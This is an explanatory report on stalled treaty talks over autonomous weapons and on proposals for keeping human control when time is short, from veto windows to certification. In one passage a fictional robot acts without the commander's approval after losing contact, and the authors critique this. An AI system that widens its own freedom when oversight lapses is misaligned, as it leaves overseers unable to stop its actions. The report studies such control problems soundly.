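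Several states besides the United States and Russia have resisted binding rules. Two European Union diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had done so, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026). France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany wanted an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol. China told the preparatory meeting that it supported developing rules within the CCW and a mandate acceptable to all, which left its position on a treaty open.

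### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Løvold (2026) reports in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed in October 2026 to hold 25 days of treaty negotiations in 2027. The CCW's review conference took up the proposal in Geneva the following month. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, so delegates negotiated informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines.

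In Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, the campaigner Magnus Løvold traces how the proposal changed.

| Stage of the conference | Proposed task |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" appears as an alternative to "negotiate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that mainly specifies existing law |
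| Saturday, about 2:00 a.m. | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate" an instrument, with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

Russia's delegation reportedly had no instructions allowing it to accept "negotiations" of any kind. Under the final decision, the expert group will elaborate an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether it is binding. The conference's Swiss president called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted that the decision gave no clear mandate to negotiate a treaty.

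Both reactions are reasonable, because the group now has an instrument to draft but Russia or the United States can still block binding rules at the end. Løvold concludes that states serious about a treaty must pursue it outside the CCW. They could adopt one without Russian or American consent, as states did with landmines in 1997, but it would not bind the countries that stayed out.

### Whether "meaningful human control" is too vague

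Even states that want a treaty would have to decide what it requires. In the Lieber Institute article, the legal scholar Masoud Zamani argues that "meaningful human control" has not become a clear and enforceable standard. Some writers treat it as a moral demand to preserve human dignity, others as a test of who makes operational decisions, and others as a means of complying with existing law. A weapon could be acceptable under one of these interpretations and not another. For example, a torpedo that follows a captain's careful plan may comply with the law even though nobody controls it after launch.

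Zamani also objects that the Secretary-General's list mixes legal aims with technical features and ignores differences between weapons. A munition that cannot return once activated would fail a strict demand for an off switch, yet the person responsible for launching it may be easy to identify. A computer system that plans whole operations might satisfy the demand but still leave people with little part in the planning. He adds that remote control can fail, as it often did with Russia's Uran-9 ground robot in Syria.

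His alternative is to treat human control as a framework for designing, reviewing and approving weapons, rather than a test for each moment of battle. Legal reviews of new weapons, which Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires, would be central to it. This approach would suit weapons that cannot be recalled. It would be less useful where a supervisor is supposed to intervene during an attack, unless reviewers also tested whether crews could intervene in time.

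Vagueness alone is not a decisive objection. Article 57 uses vague terms such as "feasible" and "excessive", and "appropriate levels of human judgment" has the same weakness as the phrase American diplomats reject. Human Rights Watch also cares less about the exact term than about what it requires. But a vague rule is harder to enforce when the facts are secret, and outsiders rarely learn how long a crew had to decide or what its screens showed.

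### Seconds and fatigue

Article 57 and Directive 3000.09 set no minimum time for a human decision and no standard for operator fatigue. The ICRC's proposed additions and the control measures listed in the December 2025 draft don't set either one, and In den Bosch mentioned neither when he presented the September report.

It would be hard to choose a single length, in seconds, for an operator's veto window. Five seconds might be ample for an operator who has followed one target for an hour but useless for one who has just looked up from another target. When a ship is making its last defence against a missile, the whole engagement could take less than five seconds. Diplomats would also have to agree on when the window begins, since an alert that reaches the console late uses up part of it.

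Omitting fatigue is harder to justify, because armed forces already regulate it elsewhere. The US Air Force, for example, normally requires a 12-hour rest period before aircrew begin flying duty. Under Article 57, exhaustion might even count in an operator's favour, because a tired person can feasibly check less. The stronger legal question would then be whether the commanders who set the shifts could have provided a rested crew.

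## Proposals for keeping control when time is short

The law sets no minimum time for a human decision, but policy analysts, philosophers and engineers have proposed several ways to keep people in control of fast weapons. Some proposals would slow the weapon down, and others would move the human decision to a calmer time before the fight. None is based on a trial in which crews had to stop mistaken attacks, so the best available check is evidence from experiments and accidents.

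### Five seconds before an attack

In 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon kills. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, but they would have to notify Congress. The rule would also exempt defences that must act without delay. As examples, ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* lists Trophy and Iron Fist, which protect vehicles by destroying incoming rockets within milliseconds, and systems that shoot down artillery and mortar shells.

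The rule would help most with operators who approve recommendations as fast as they appear. ARI gives the hypothetical example of a naval officer whose screen shows 94 percent confidence that an approaching boat is hostile. She authorises the strike without asking what accounts for the other 6 percent, or whether the radio signal the software matched to the boat came from it. Five seconds would give her time to at least notice that she doesn't know the answers to those questions.

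The rule would also make human approval the default, so officials would have to justify removing it. This could matter more than the exact number of seconds.

The value of the five seconds depends on what happens when they run out. If the weapon needs approval, an operator who is still unsure can withhold it. If the weapon fires unless someone objects, most vetoes could come too late. In the earlier veto example, half of all operators reacted within 4 seconds and a stop order took 2 seconds to work. With a five-second window, only about 28 percent of vetoes would arrive in time. If the stop order worked instantly, the share would be 67 percent. Congress could prevent some of this loss by starting the five seconds when the alert reaches the screen and ending them at the last moment a stop order still works.

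Congress would also have to decide what happens when several recommendations arrive together. If 12 drones each found a target at the same moment, all 12 waiting periods could run out together, leaving one operator less than half a second per target. A rule that guaranteed the operator five seconds for each target would avoid this, but the last drone would then wait a minute.

### Where the five seconds come from

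ARI bases its lower limit on the driver studies described earlier. Based on those studies, five seconds is a reasonable guess at how long a person needs to take in a scene, but judging what an aircraft is doing probably takes longer.

The upper limit has a weaker basis. ARI treats ten seconds as the point beyond which waiting does real harm, citing research in which position updates that were about ten seconds late made it harder to identify friends. That research tested late information rather than thinking time, so it doesn't establish an upper limit on how long a soldier should think. A soldier who watches an up-to-date display for ten seconds gains information, while one whose display is ten seconds late stays ten seconds behind however quickly they decide.

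The risk in waiting comes from what the enemy or target does in the meantime. An incoming missile gets closer, or a truck drives away. Sometimes waiting gives the operator better information, as it probably would have when the Patriot system misclassified a British Tornado jet.

ARI uses the Tornado as its main example of a decision made too fast, and says the operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact. The Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry says the crew had about a minute to decide whether to engage. If the inquiry is right, the crew fired even though they had about 12 times the proposed minimum.

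ARI also argues that an operator cannot assess a recommendation and override it when an engagement takes ten seconds or less, which is hard to reconcile with a five-second rule. ARI responds that five seconds is the least that could work, and that commanders should require more where there are many civilians or the target is ambiguous. It calls time "necessary but insufficient" and also asks for better training and displays. This response is fair, but it means that obeying the rule would be poor evidence of control. Holbrook and colleagues' participants could take as long as they liked and still often deferred to a robot that was guessing.

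### Defences against missiles that are not missiles

The exemption for incoming munitions creates a larger problem. In both Patriot errors and on the *Gettysburg*, crews thought they were facing incoming missiles. If the exemption depended on how the software or the crew identified the target, the five-second rule would not have applied to any of these attacks.

Congress could instead exempt particular weapons, such as a system that can only hit rockets a short distance from a vehicle and is therefore unlikely to destroy an airliner. Patriot can destroy an airliner, so it would stay under the rule. Its crew would need a waiver, or five seconds to spare, when a real ballistic missile arrived.

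### Losing time to a faster enemy

ARI accepts that a five-second minimum would be a disadvantage if China or Russia fielded weapons that fire at machine speed. But it argues that American forces already operate with slow data links, and that even fast systems such as Aegis and Patriot leave their supervisors a few seconds. Forces can therefore fight with some delay, though adding more could still harm them. The disadvantage would be smaller if the five seconds ran while the launcher was turning toward the target.

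The model of decision cycles by Ahern and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much a force loses by being slower. The table assumes two equal forces, each perfectly synchronized internally, with one always five seconds behind the other. The percentages are shares of each side's physical lethality.

| Length of a decision cycle | Lag as an angle | Slower side | Faster side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 2.5° | 48% | 52% |
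| 1 minute | 30° | 25% | 75% |
| 20 seconds | 90° | 0% | 100% |

No battle data support these exact figures, but the pattern is plausible. Five seconds would hardly affect a planned strike on a bridge but could decide a fight between two ships. The waiver exists for such fights, so commanders would probably use it most when their operators had the least time. The notices to Congress would at least show how often that happened.

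### Writing the orders beforehand

An operator who has too little time to make decisions during an attack may have had enough time beforehand. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes an "advance control directive", in which a commander records what an autonomous system may and may not do while nobody can supervise it. The proposal is modeled on the advance care directive, in which patients record which treatments they would refuse if they later became unable to decide.

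The directive would describe the machine and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather it can handle, the missions it may carry out and the risks the commander accepts. It would also name who is accountable for each function and specify what the machine must record for later review. The commander would prepare it with lawyers, engineers and simulation experts.

Devitt proposes rehearsing in simulation at a speed that suits people. The simulation would slow down a cyber defence that acts faster than anyone can follow, so that the commander could examine each decision, and speed up a long undersea patrol so that the commander did not lose interest. Devitt also mentions an existing war-game tool that delays messages and corrupts sensor readings. A commander could use such a tool to learn how the machine behaves when friendly aircraft stop answering, as seemed to happen on the *Gettysburg*.

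The main advantage of deciding in advance is that the person can be rested, fed and safe, but it also prevents a frightened operator from breaking the rules. A machine that followed Iran's rule against firing without an order would not have shot down Flight 752, even with its radar misaligned. But a machine would follow a bad rule just as reliably. If the *Gettysburg*'s reported order to destroy anything not identified as friendly had been written into a machine's directive, the machine would have attacked the same jets.

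Devitt admits that advance care directives have a disappointing record in medicine. Patients' conditions change quickly, and earlier conversations seldom go deep enough to cover what happens. A machine also cannot reconsider the agreement. Devitt replies that planners can limit a machine to the functions they can foresee.

That reply works for a torpedo with one ship to sink, but less well for the swarm in the earlier example, which arrives after the tank formation has scattered. The directive could require the drones to return without attacking unless at least eight tanks are within 500 metres of one another. This would solve the problem only if someone had foreseen that the tanks might scatter, and if the drones counted them correctly. Devitt gives the example of a sensor that identifies a truck with 95 percent confidence when the enemy has put out cardboard wheels as a decoy.

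An expiry time would guard against some changes that nobody foresaw. A directive that lapsed after ten minutes could not authorise an attack based on information that was hours old. But an expiry time would not help if the situation changed in the first minute.

### Giving the machine an aim instead of a list

A detailed plan can also fail by being too rigid. Devitt cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led to disaster for the British. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) uses Devitt's phrase for a looser arrangement based on mission command, a practice in many Western armies. The commander states a mission's purpose, limits and intended result, and the subordinate decides how to achieve it.

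Hepworth and colleagues argue that constant control does not suit war, because it needs a constant radio link that an enemy can jam. They illustrate the alternative with a fictional story about a robot vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier to surgery:

1. The commander chooses a partly covered route and tells the robot to put concealment ahead of speed. If a change of route would add more than 5 percent to the journey time, the robot must notify the commander with a recommendation.
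2. The robot raises more dust than expected and slows down to stay hidden. This adds 2 to 3 percent, so it carries on and reports the change.
3. A fallen tree blocks the track. The detour would add 7 percent, and the robot's message to the commander fails to get through.
4. The robot takes the detour without an answer. The commander receives the message partway through and approves.

Hepworth and colleagues present the ambulance's detour as the kind of initiative a commander would expect from a good soldier. They are probably right about the ambulance, since waiting beside the tree could have killed the patient. The same behaviour would be dangerous in a weapon, because the robot gained more freedom when it lost contact, and an enemy can cause that by jamming. A human who is asked for approval after a missile has hit can no longer stop the attack. The Pentagon's directive instead limits what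 some uncrewed weapons may attack once they lose contact.

An armed force could let a machine change its route but never its target. Hepworth and colleagues want tested and certified limits on what a machine may do. But in their story the machine relaxes one of its limits, so a commander would need to know beforehand which limits the machine can never relax.

The story is also the main evidence that machines can follow a commander's intent. In an earlier assessment, R. J. Bunker answered "yes and no" to whether they can. Hepworth and colleagues change the answer to "yes" after examining how their fictional robot behaves. The robot's behavior shows that the idea is coherent, but not that a real machine can do it.

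They acknowledge that researchers have measured how well people understand a machine, mostly with questionnaires, but have not defined what it would mean for the machine to understand the mission. In the story, the robot repeats its orders before leaving. This would catch a misheard order, but a machine could repeat "avoid delay" perfectly and still give it too much weight.

### Matching control to the task

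Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, reject any single rule for all weapons. They adapt a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey, which runs from the most human control to the least:

1. A person chooses the target and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests several targets and a person chooses among them.
3. Software chooses the target and a person must approve it.
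4. Software chooses the target and attacks, while a person can override it.
5. Software chooses the target and attacks under goals that people set beforehand.

The level of control a weapon needs would depend on what it attacks, where it operates and how it works. A weapon that learns, operates in a swarm or loiters in search of targets would need more control, because its behaviour is harder to predict. Amoroso and Tamburrini would require one of the first two levels unless states had agreed on an exception. The table gives the main exceptions they suggest.

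| Type of attack | Least control allowed |
|---|---|
| Planned attack on a target people have already chosen | A person confirms that nothing has changed and approves |
| Attack on people or occupied vehicles where there are no civilians, such as on the high seas | A person approves each target |
| Defence solely against objects, such as incoming shells | A person supervises and can override |

Amoroso and Tamburrini object to settling everything at the planning stage, as the Dutch government had proposed. The Israeli Harpy NG can circle for up to nine hours looking for enemy radar. In that time the enemy could move a radar next to a school, and the people who launched the weapon would have no way to respond. They would therefore rule out the fifth level, except where the time and area are so small that people have in effect chosen the target.

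Some armed forces have decided that a weapon needed more human control for a particular war. An early version of the British Brimstone missile could only find targets by itself. This did not meet the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force had the missile modified to let a person select the target with a laser.

A weakness of the scheme is that it allows the lowest level of human control in defence against fast attacks, when a supervisor has little time to intervene. Amoroso and Tamburrini warn that supervision at superhuman speed gives only an illusion of control, but they accept it for defences such as Israel's Iron Dome because the targets are rockets and shells. A misclassified aircraft would fall under this exception, as it would under the exemption from the five-second rule.

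Considering location partly answers this objection. A Patriot battery might qualify for the exception over an empty sea, but not in the 2003 Iraq War, when the skies were full of friendly aircraft. Someone would still have to notice when conditions changed, as they did when the waters around the *Vincennes* became a battlefield while an airliner was preparing to take off.

A higher level of control would not by itself have saved Flight 655, because people on the *Vincennes* chose the target and started the attack. The scale specifies who decides, but not how much time they have or how tired they may be. Amoroso and Tamburrini do ask for training and for displays that show why the machine proposes a target. States could add a condition about the crew, such as requiring a second person to approve attacks when the first has been awake for 20 hours.

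At present, a state can keep its freedom to build weapons by blocking negotiations. Under the proposed treaty's strict default, a state that wanted an exception would have to persuade the others, so deadlock would work against it. Agreement on exceptions would still be difficult, and the treaty would bind only the states that joined.

### Testing the weapon instead of trusting the supervisor

Mary Cummings, the former fighter pilot who wrote the Technology and Society article, doubts that control in the last seconds is worth much, because putting an operator under extreme time pressure with too much information is far from meaningful control. She would replace it with "meaningful human certification". People would first certify the target and the conditions under which an attack is legitimate. Engineers would then have to prove that the weapon can find that target, and respond to unexpected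 events, better than a person in similar circumstances.

Cummings also wants manufacturers to share the burden of proof. She would end the American practice of protecting them from liability for battlefield accidents, which would give them a stronger reason to look for faults before a sale.

Cummings's best example is the Tomahawk cruise missile, which can hit a building from more than 1,000 miles away with an accuracy of about a metre. But few targets stay as still as a building, and she wrote in 2019 that computer vision was far too unreliable for moving ones and that engineers did not know how to predict its mistakes. One program she cites could recognise a school bus in a normal position but not when it was lying on its side, as vehicles on a battlefield often are.

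Software has improved greatly since 2019, but good average results still do not show how it will perform in a new place. ARI gives the example of Maven, an American system that identifies objects in images. Its developers had trained it largely on images from the war in Afghanistan, and it was of little use in Ukraine in 2022 until they added images from there. ARI therefore proposes its own certification before the government buys a system. Each system would come with a document listing gaps in its training data, known failures and unsuitable uses.

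Certification also requires many tests when errors are rare. If software makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials, testers can be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below about 3/*n*. To show with that confidence that an air-defence system misclassifies fewer than one in 4,000 friendly flights, they would need about 12,000 friendly flights without an error. Coalition aircraft flew that many in about nine days in 2003, so an army could collect the data by running the software without connecting it to a launcher.

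Real attacks are much rarer. To show that the system misses fewer than one in 100 ballistic missiles, testers would need about 300 missiles without a miss. Patriot engaged nine in a month in 2003, and at that rate it would take almost three years of war to reach 300. Testers would have to use simulated missiles instead, and the result would depend on how realistic the simulations were. They would also have to repeat much of the work after a major software update. An enemy who studied the system could look for cases the tests hadn't covered.

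"Better than a person" also needs a definition. A machine might easily outperform a crew that had not slept for two days and still do worse than a rested one. Comparing it only with the exhausted crew would let an armed force use its own bad staffing to argue for automation.

Amoroso and Tamburrini also object that a machine with fewer errors overall can still make errors that a person would easily avoid. They mention image-recognition programs that mistook school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. A supervisor could catch such mistakes if there were time. Certification is therefore a good way to find out where a supervisor adds little, but it does not show that supervisors add little everywhere.

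### Designing the team and trying it out

Van Diggelen and colleagues start with the team of people and machines rather than the weapon. They work through a realistic mission with soldiers and other people it would affect, and look for decisions that involve human values such as safety or privacy. Designers then give those decisions to people and the remaining work to machines.

Researchers have proposed reusable arrangements, called team design patterns, for keeping control when time is short. In one, a drone surveys an area by itself until the person watching sees civilians and takes over. In another, the person decides before the mission that the drone must not fly low over civilians. A third combines an early decision with a final human check just before the machine acts. In a fourth, the machine detects a morally difficult situation and hands the decision to a person.

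Each pattern has a different weakness when time is short. The first depends on the operator noticing the civilians, which a tired operator may not do. The fourth removes the need for constant watching, but the machine has to detect the problem early enough for the operator to understand it. The researchers warn against transfers of control that surprise the operator, and they say the patterns support human control but do not guarantee it.

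They propose three measures of whether a team has control:

- whether people feel in control, according to questionnaires and interviews
- whether the decision-makers had enough expertise, time and situation awareness
- whether team members later judge that the team acted ethically

The second measure matters most for a late veto. People can feel in control while the machine does nothing wrong, and they may approve of a decision afterwards because they never learned what they missed.

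The researchers tried an early design with eight soldiers. Each soldier walked on a treadmill through a virtual town and worked with an unarmed, dog-shaped robot to search for victims after an explosion damaged a block of flats. Some soldiers wanted control without having to approve many of the robot's actions. They also felt less in control when the robot was out of sight, and had trouble telling whether it was friendly.

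These comments led the researchers to add requirements for less communication and a clearer view of where the robot was and what it was doing. That is a useful result for an inexpensive trial, but it does not show that the patterns work, because the researchers had not yet chosen any for the team. They also did not test whether the soldiers could stop a wrong action in time.

The soldiers' dislike of frequent approvals is a problem for Amoroso and Tamburrini's strict default, which would require many of them. The researchers suggest making more decisions before the mission, which reduces interruptions but brings back the problem of outdated orders. A team could limit both interruptions and outdated orders by settling routine questions in advance and keeping live approval for the use of force.

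### How the proposals compare

The proposals mostly change how much of the operator's reaction time falls within the attack. None of them makes a radio link faster or repairs a damaged machine, so a slow link still uses up part of any veto window, and a weapon that responds weakly to commands may be unable to turn away even when the order arrives in time. Directives and certification could partly address damage by specifying when a faulty machine must stop and testing whether it does.

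| Proposal | Effect on delay | Loss of efficiency it addresses | What it assumes | A test that would show it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-second minimum | Removes none, but leaves more room for reaction time | Errors from haste | The operator is free, alert and has current information | Give crews 0, 5 or 10 seconds at random, and count wrong attacks stopped and real threats missed |
| Advance control directive | Moves reaction time to before the attack, but makes the information older | Fatigue and stress in combat; some damage to the machine | Planners foresee the situation and the machine recognises it | Change the situation after the commander signs, and count attacks that should have stopped |
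| Meaningful human command | Avoids waiting for the link on decisions left to the machine | Overload from constant approvals | The machine interprets the aim as the commander meant it | Cut the link, and compare the machine's choices with those the commander would have made |
| Control that varies with the task | Removes none, but forbids some attacks that people cannot follow | Automatic approval of whatever the machine proposes | States agree on exceptions and notice when conditions change | Run the same attacks at each level of control, with civilians appearing unexpectedly |
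| Certification | Removes the operator's reaction time where no supervisor is needed | Operator fatigue and stress; some damage to the machine | Tests resemble the war and the enemy cannot easily fool the system | Compare the weapon with rested crews while a separate team tries to deceive both |
| Team design and testing | Shortens late or confusing takeovers | Overload and poor situation awareness | Behaviour in the laboratory carries over to combat | Compare patterns with rested and tired crews, over good and jammed links |
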